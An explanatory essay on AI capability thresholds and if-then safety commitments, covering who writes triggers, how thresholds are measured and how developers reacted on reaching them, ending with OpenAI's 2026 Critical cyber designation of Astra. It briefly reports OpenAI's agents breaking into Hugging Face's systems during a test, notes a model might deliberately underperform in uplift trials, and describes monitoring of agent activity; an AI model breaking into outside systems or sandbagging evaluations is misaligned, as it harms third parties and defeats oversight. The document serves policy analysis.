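# Capability Thresholds That Oblige AI Developers, and Whether a Trigger Written by One Party Binds Another

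## What a capability threshold is and who can write one

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, specified in advance, at which a developer has a duty to add safeguards, restrict access to a model, or stop building it. The threshold and the duty together make up a trigger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy built on such thresholds in September 2023. Other developers followed, and California and the European Union have since passed laws with related requirements. Thresholds are attractive because a company decides what to do about a dangerous model before it has one or has customers waiting for it.

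Outsiders can write thresholds too. A critic of the industry might list things that no AI system must ever do and, once models do them, tell the companies that they must stop. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a demand of this kind. It presents a list that someone might have written in 2020 (apparent deception, escape from a toy containment, some ability to act as an agent), counts every item as done or nearly done, and calls for a pause. No company signed that list. Deciding whether the companies must stop anyway requires knowing what a trigger has to contain and distinguishing its author (the party that writes it) from its addressee (the party whose conduct it is meant to govern).

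### The parts of an if-then commitment

Triggers usually take the form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons in detail. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of if-then commitments the year before.

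It begins with a capability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire, which is the model's ability to coach a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and he pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that companies treat certain levels of ability as a proxy for risk, and presume that a model at that level poses an unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place.

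A threshold also needs a test. The ideal test would ask novices to make the weapon in a laboratory and compare those who had the model with a control group that didn't. Nobody can run that experiment, since it involves making and releasing the weapon. Evaluators can set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute organism, but these are slow and expensive, and when Karnofsky wrote, most evaluators relied on sets of questions much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but doing well on them is only weak evidence that it has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when the tests suggest that the capability is near. The test result that triggers the duty, set below the dangerous level, is called an alert level.

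Someone must also read the results and declare the threshold met. Karnofsky's example commitment does not specify who. In discussing enforcement, he notes that some companies planned to involve their boards and to commission outside audits. In the forum discussion *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commenter similarly complained that under all the policies then published, company leadership would decide when the safeguards were sufficient, without promising to explain its reasoning. Vague wording adds to the problem, because outsiders who cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed must rely on the developer's word. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, found many commitments so vague that a reader could hardly determine whether a company had kept them.

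The duty in Karnofsky's example has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do these things should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, he adds, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Other writers might choose a different duty. Experts who took part in an Oxford study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), found only limited common ground on what companies should do after a breach.

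The last element is the condition for resuming. Karnofsky's developer waits until it can put the safeguards in place, so it can, at least in principle, end the pause itself. The critic's post would instead have companies wait until AI safety researchers agree on what mitigations are warranted, and then implement them fully. A company cannot make researchers agree, so it might have no way to end a pause on those terms.

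### Karnofsky's case for writing them early

Karnofsky gives two purposes for if-then commitments. One is to prototype regulation. Companies try out tests and safeguards, learn which are practical, and give regulators something proven to copy. In September 2024 he sketched a timeline of one or two years of voluntary commitments, then formal industry standards and third-party audits, with regulation possible in perhaps two years. The other purpose is to give developers a roadmap. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work out which safeguards it needs by then and hire accordingly. Anthropic reported a similar effect, saying that its security and red-teaming teams, among others, had to recruit quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level in its policy.

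He also argues that people can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects the tripwire capability next year will expect the commitment to produce serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away, or will never come, will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

This seems right about signing, but part of the disagreement shifts to where the level should be set and what counts as reaching it. The bargain also depends on timing. The sceptic accepts because the burden looks remote, and a list written after models have already done the things on it doesn't offer that deal. This is one drawback of a retroactive trigger, whether or not its author is right about the danger.

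Karnofsky expects that voluntary commitments alone will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also expects more developers to reach any given capability as it gets cheaper, including some who never made a commitment. So that careful developers don't simply lose to careless ones, he allows for an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. Under wording METR had drafted for such a clause, the developer would continue scaling but tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also work with those authorities to limit scaling by every developer, including itself.

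### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR first put the idea to companies in early 2023. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy lead Chris Painter recalls that the core question was which specific abilities companies would not yet be prepared to handle safely if their models had them. Anthropic responded with its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, attach mitigations to each, and be prepared to pause. OpenAI released a beta of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These documents have many names, but "safety framework" covers them all. Four companies had one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI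 Safety Frameworks* (2024).

The larger push came from governments. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, and four more joined later. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agrees to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it will do if a model meets them. In the extreme, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

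The text contains no threshold, despite that strong wording. Each company promised to set its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it explains why in public. A footnote also allows signatories to define thresholds by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model is used, rather than by capability. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

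The companies were to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in both its March and December editions. The other eight signatories had produced nothing that METR counted as a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six of the eight as having no framework at all, including Mistral AI and the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Pistillo notes, however, that seventeen Chinese developers had made a parallel set of voluntary commitments at home, which included defining baselines for safety risk.

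A published framework need not contain a trigger, either. METR's breakdown of the twelve runs as follows.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Only six companies appear in all three rows: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this count, half of the published frameworks combined a capability threshold with a stated willingness to stop both releasing and building. Companies also revise these documents, so the count can go out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version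 3.4.

### Author and addressee

In all twelve frameworks, unlike the critic's list, the developer wrote the thresholds for itself. This is the usual case, and in substance it includes the Seoul commitments, since governments convened the companies but left them to set the thresholds. When the author and addressee are the same party, the addressee has clearly given its assent, meaning an act by which it accepted the obligation. But the obligation may not hold firmly, because the company that set the threshold also runs most of the tests, interprets them, and can publish a new version of the document.

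An outsider may also write a threshold for a developer. Karnofsky encouraged government AI safety institutes and civil society groups to publish non-binding guidance on which triggers developers should adopt, partly to set a more ambitious yardstick than profit-seeking companies had so far been willing to accept. METR has drafted example frameworks, but cautions that they are illustrative and not even recommendations. Companies remain free to decline both kinds of proposal. The critic's post goes further, presenting a unilateral trigger, written without the agreement of the party it addresses, as sufficient ground for a pause now.

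A developer has no authority to impose its thresholds on rivals. It might want to, because pausing alone may only give a competitor the lead. METR's escape clause addresses this by releasing the cautious company from its promise. *Coordinated Pausing* instead explores having all frontier developers pause once one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That requires something closer to a reciprocal trigger, which each party accepts only if the others accept it and visibly comply.

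Finally, a state can write thresholds for developers, and it does not need their consent if it legislates. But much of what states have written about thresholds is not legislation. The British guidance of October 2023 was advice. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. That agreement committed governments to further work but did not bind companies.

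Binding laws also differ in how much of the trigger the state writes. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold directly. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that providers should be able to contest this presumption quickly. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduces, instead requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Developers therefore choose their own thresholds but are legally accountable for them.

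## How a threshold is specified

A company, critic or legislature that writes a threshold has to turn a feared harm into a limit that a model can be tested against. The writer describes a threat scenario, names the capability that would make it possible, chooses a test as a proxy for that capability, and sets an alert level low enough to leave time for safeguards. Each step involves some guesswork, so a precise number can depend on a vague judgement made in an earlier step.

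### From a feared harm to a test

One candidate for a threshold is a model's ability to guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out four criteria that such an ability should meet before a developer builds a threshold around it. A model with the ability, if widely deployed without special precautions, must add to the risks society already faces. The potential damage must be very high, and Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Effective safeguards must be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looks plausible. Finally, the ability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

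These conditions exclude many scenarios. AI could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale, for example, but banks might respond to early incidents by improving their detection before losses grew too large. The weapons scenario meets them because some human experts have the relevant knowledge, a model with similar knowledge could advise many people at once, and a single success could be catastrophic.

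Karnofsky's primer turns this scenario into a tripwire, the ability to coach a novice through making such a weapon. Nobody can test that ability directly, so Karnofsky pairs it with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. In this case, the test might be whether the model can coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but no practical test could settle the matter further. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

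For routine use, evaluators can design simpler tests of whatever a model would need to pass the limit eval. Failing a simple test is stronger evidence that a model can't pass the limit eval than passing is that it can. Once a model passes, evaluators therefore have to move on to a harder test, and eventually they run out of simple ones.

How much a cheap test reveals depends on which part of the threat it covers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one:

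P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 30 percent chance of completing the stages that require information and a 2 percent chance of completing those that require practical skill. The overall chance is then 0.6 percent. A model that raised the first figure to 90 percent would triple the overall chance to 1.8 percent, but better information alone could not raise it above 2 percent.

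Question-and-answer tests mostly cover the informational stages, where Anterola and colleagues report that models are already near the ceiling. The practical stages affect the final probability more but have far fewer tests. Anterola and colleagues don't find the practical barriers very reassuring, since laboratory automation and design software are lowering them, and an attacker blocked on one route may have another.

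The closest thing to a limit eval found in this field was Anthropic's series of uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model's help. Scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had specified beforehand that a factor of 2 would be its warning sign. Its evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. A model might also recognise that it is in a trial and do worse than it could.

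### Levels described in words

Developers have mostly written their thresholds as descriptions of what a model can do or the additional harm it could cause. Anterola and colleagues collected wording from three leading developers, which is summarized below.

| Developer and version | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological weapons: lower level | Chemical and biological weapons: upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
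| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | High: gives novices meaningful help towards known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help |
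| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | One level: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |

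A threshold written as a description stays close to the harm and doesn't go out of date when models outgrow a particular test. Its weakness is that it relies on imprecise words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (Astra is its newest flagship model) explains the Critical cyber level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is easy to understand, but two competent testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be. The wording may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework.

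Anthropic has run into this problem with its own levels. In the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. On CB-2, it conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not passed CB-2, because the literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. That may well be the right judgement about the danger, but an outsider with the published text and the test results could reach the opposite answer, and the text alone would not show who was right. Anterola and colleagues add that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would settle the question. It requires a "compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe.

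### Benchmark scores and task lengths

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so a threshold set at a certain score leaves less to interpretation. But once models solve nearly every problem, the benchmark saturates and can no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of security puzzles, as an indicator because leading models score about 93 percent on it.

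The score also depends on how the test is set up. CyberGym draws its tasks from real software vulnerabilities. The best published success rate on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20 percent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing software. A threshold of 50 percent "on CyberGym" would be nearly meaningless unless it specified the tasks and the testing software.

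Even a valid test score may not show the capability a threshold was meant to detect. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score around 52 percent and human experts around 22 percent. A threshold set at expert performance would therefore have been crossed, although measured help with a complete attack remains low.

Task length gives a more open-ended scale, though any particular set of tasks has a maximum. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, measured by how long those people take, at which a model succeeds about half the time. This suits fears about models that act on their own for long periods better than it suits the weapons case, where the model advises and a person does the work. The length of task that models can complete has grown regularly, which makes the scale convenient for working out an alert level.

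### Setting the alert level

Suppose that a threat analysis places the dangerous level at C, and that the measure grows by a factor of g each month as the developer builds better models. The developer needs d months to finish testing and install safeguards. In that time people may also learn to get more out of the same model, by giving it better tools or letting it work for longer, which multiplies its result by e. If the tests show a level of A today, the developer should expect to face

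A × g^d × e

by the time its safeguards are ready. To be ready in time, it needs this to be no higher than C. The highest result at which it can afford to start is therefore

A = C / (g^d × e)

Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level C is a task length of 30 hours and that task length doubles every four months, so the monthly growth factor g is the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. If d is 4 months and e is 1.5, then g^d = 2 and A = 30 / (2 × 1.5) = 10 hours, so the duty has to begin at a third of the dangerous level.

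The alert level depends heavily on the developer's speed. If safeguards took eight months instead of four, it would drop to 5 hours. Infrequent testing also lowers the alert level, because a model could pass it just after one round of tests and go unnoticed until the next. With two months between rounds, d should be 6, and the alert level falls to about 7 hours.

The factor e is easy to overlook because it concerns a model the developer has already tested. In the cyber tests that Anterola and colleagues discuss, results improved by up to 59 percent when testers let a model process 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) on a task instead of 10 million, and the gains had not levelled off. These tests didn't measure task length, so they don't establish that 1.5 is right for it. They do show that a threshold is more lenient than it looks if it doesn't state how much computing power testers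 should use, because a model that stays below the threshold in a test with little computing power may cross it when given more.

The growth factor causes more trouble, because the formula assumes that recent growth will continue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on its index of combined benchmarks sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Suppose that growth in task length sped up by the same proportion just after a developer had set its alert at 10 hours. Four months later, with e still at 1.5, the developer would face a level of about 56 hours, nearly twice what it considered dangerous. The correct alert level would have been a little over 5 hours. A careful author would set g higher than the recent trend suggests and accept some false alarms.

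The method fails when the measure saturates. METR has said that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In the worked example, the alert level of 10 hours is within the reliable range, but the dangerous level of 30 is not. If a new model jumped from 8 hours to above 16, METR could report that the model had passed the alert level but not whether it was at 17 hours or 40, so the developer wouldn't know whether there were still four months left. Nobody could estimate g from results that were all recorded as "more than 16" either. With the same values for growth, delay and improved use, the alert level stays at or below 16 hours only if the dangerous level is at most 48. Evaluators need longer tasks to guard against a higher dangerous level.

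### Training compute

A compute threshold can be applied without testing the model. A common approximation for a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), just above the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

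The main advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer can work out the figure before training begins, so the duty can begin then too. An auditor can check the figure against records of hardware and running time. The model can't affect it by underperforming on purpose, and no one has to agree on what "significant help" means.

But compute is only a proxy for the abilities that cause concern, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. As training methods become more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a capability that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need a quarter of that two years later, and a model that had it would fall below the threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus,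 speaking personally, that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from gains in efficiency rather than from more compute. A fixed threshold also misses any ability a model gains after training from better tools and a larger token budget.

Compute also does not measure what a model learned, so two models trained with the same amount of it may differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. Compute therefore seems better suited to deciding which models to examine closely than to deciding which ones are dangerous.

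### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its log-perplexity is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

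L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

A lower log-perplexity, L, is better. Perplexity is exp(L), and can be thought of as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means about 2.7 options and 0.8 means about 2.2.

OpenAI released scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8, with the mathematical breakthroughs starting after an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

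Karnofsky takes the usual approach of starting from a harm and looking for a test, whereas a perplexity limit would apply before anyone had identified the harm. If important abilities keep appearing unexpectedly, as they apparently have, thresholds derived from known scenarios will miss some of them. The drawback of a perplexity limit is that nobody can say why it should be 0.70 rather than 0.65. The proposal leaves that open, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that it sets no first limit or date.

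Pachocki attaches four caveats, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Developers use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare. He believes that they could find transferable methods if they made transparency a goal.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. Its value lies in the expectation that progress on it will bring new abilities.
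- It leaves out advances made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is partly unpredictable, so a log-perplexity of zero is presumably out of reach, and as models approach the floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

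Omitting later training is a serious flaw in a safety threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable over that period, mainly through reasoning and other training after the first stage, and a developer watching only perplexity would have seen almost none of that improvement. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection as Pachocki about comparisons between companies. Even models from one company may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and this changes the average. Perplexity does reflect efficiency gains that compute misses, so Tenobrus considers it the better measure, though not necessarily the right one.

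An alert level for perplexity is calculated by subtraction rather than division, because the score falls by an amount each month instead of growing by a factor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If a developer wanted four months' warning before reaching an illustrative limit of 0.70, the alert level would be about 0.707 at the older rate and about 0.752 at the newer one. At the newer rate, an alert at 0.707 would leave the developer about two weeks. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of held-out data is small.

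Relying on perplexity alone would be unwise. OpenAI's later statement on shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for thresholds that use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

### Comparing and auditing thresholds

Even if each developer had chosen sensible measures, outsiders would still have trouble comparing the results. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for cyber attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. In cyber security, OpenAI's levels are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold is based on how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold without either company making an error. Anthropic's policy once discussed a cyber threshold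 without setting one, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. Testers gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six. OpenAI classified its model as High, which required additional safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so it required nothing in response to the stronger result, though Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

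Auditing is harder still. Companies often use private tests that third parties can't repeat. Where a threshold depends on expected harm, the auditor also has to know how well the safeguards work: how often identity checks admit the wrong customer, how often users get around the monitoring, and how secure the weights are. Much of that information may exist only inside the company, if it exists at all. A developer can therefore claim to have met commitments similar to its competitors' while acting on weaker ones, and the authors fear that this will push competitors towards the weaker standard.

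One paper tries to convert the cyber thresholds into a common unit, expected annual harm. For each type of attack, this is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. Subtracting the harm expected without AI gives the amount that a model adds. For public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper's central estimate is about $68 billion a year. The paper cautions that this estimate rests on values it assumed and on a global baseline of $500 billion that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor would have to measure than for its total. It also shows that the same model can be acceptable for internal use and unacceptable for public release.

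Their proposed minimum threshold for cyber attacks doesn't depend on these dollar figures. Enhanced safeguards would begin once a model could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the testing software, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens all fixed beforehand. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of triggering the safeguards in ten trials, and about a 63 percent chance in a hundred. The number of trials therefore determines how strict the threshold is, and has to be part of the agreement.

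They could not propose a working minimum for biological weapons. The three companies' wording is fairly similar at the lower level, but no single available test covers the whole course of an attack, still has room for higher scores, and has been validated across companies.

For AI research, the paper suggests a threshold that it considers compatible with all three companies' language: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. By the time anyone could declare that threshold met, AI would have advanced by fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress, so the threshold would need its own alert level. The choice of measure would also matter. The paper would measure progress by benchmark scores, but on log-perplexity OpenAI's progress since February 2026 has been about seven times faster than before, which would satisfy the speed condition. OpenAI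 attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so by its account the condition that a model caused the acceleration remains unmet. To check that account, an auditor would need to see how OpenAI's researchers and models divide the work.

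## What developers did when they reached their own thresholds

Two developers announced in 2025 that a new model might have reached one of their thresholds for biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, and said it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution.

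### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

Under an ordinary reading, a threshold creates a duty once someone shows that the model has the capability, so a developer in doubt can carry on as before. Both companies reversed this in 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time said the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

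A simple calculation shows why a cautious developer might want this rule. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that a model has reached the threshold. Going without safeguards leads to a loss L if it has, and adding them wastes a cost C if it hasn't. The safeguards are worth adding when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, the safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5 percent. A developer that waited until it was 90 percent sure would leave models unprotected at every probability between those two figures. This rule also gives developers a reason to build better tests, since they could skip the safeguards if a test showed that a model was harmless.

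The precaution was relatively easy to take in 2025 because both companies had prepared. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and had outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. Each company could therefore announce the precaution and release a possibly dangerous model on the same day. A duty to stop building is much more burdensome, so a company has more reason to insist on proof that its model is dangerous.

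The company also still judges whether it has met the burden, so a careless developer could simply announce that it had ruled out the capability.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Before OpenAI makes a decision, a test result goes through several groups, all inside the company or on its board. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The scores alone don't settle the decision, because the panel also weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence.

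A Safeguards Report then describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The advisory group recommends whether to deploy the model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may bring in outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, but the framework gives them no power to declare a threshold met or to block a release.

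At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model and suitable security while it develops one. The Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework's three Critical levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. For all three, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

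OpenAI had written a High standard by then but not a Critical one. It said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

### Astra, from the first warning to the designation

OpenAI first reached the Critical level in cyber security. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The notice announced isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

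This repeated the language of 2025, but for a level with a much heavier duty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed at the time that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's own word for the Critical level was "halt".

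OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed more pauses on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

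OpenAI cited both the threshold and a July incident as reasons for these pauses. In that incident, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

The new monitoring also reversed the burden of proof, but on a much smaller scale. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that running the monitored models took roughly 20 percent more computing power as a result.

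On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

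In the expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of the system.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the evidence covered one browser, one operating system and a set of V8 flaws. A sceptic could object that these are too few. OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and, given the doubt, chose the stricter level, which seems a sensible way to apply a vague threshold.

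### The duty to halt and the partial pauses

The table compares the framework then in force with what OpenAI did.

| Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model that has reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, needs additional safeguards during development | From 7 August, introduced stricter controls on Astra and paused work that did not meet them |
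| At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Continued some Astra work under the new controls, paused other work, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release | Judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
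| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Designated Astra as Critical before publishing an update |

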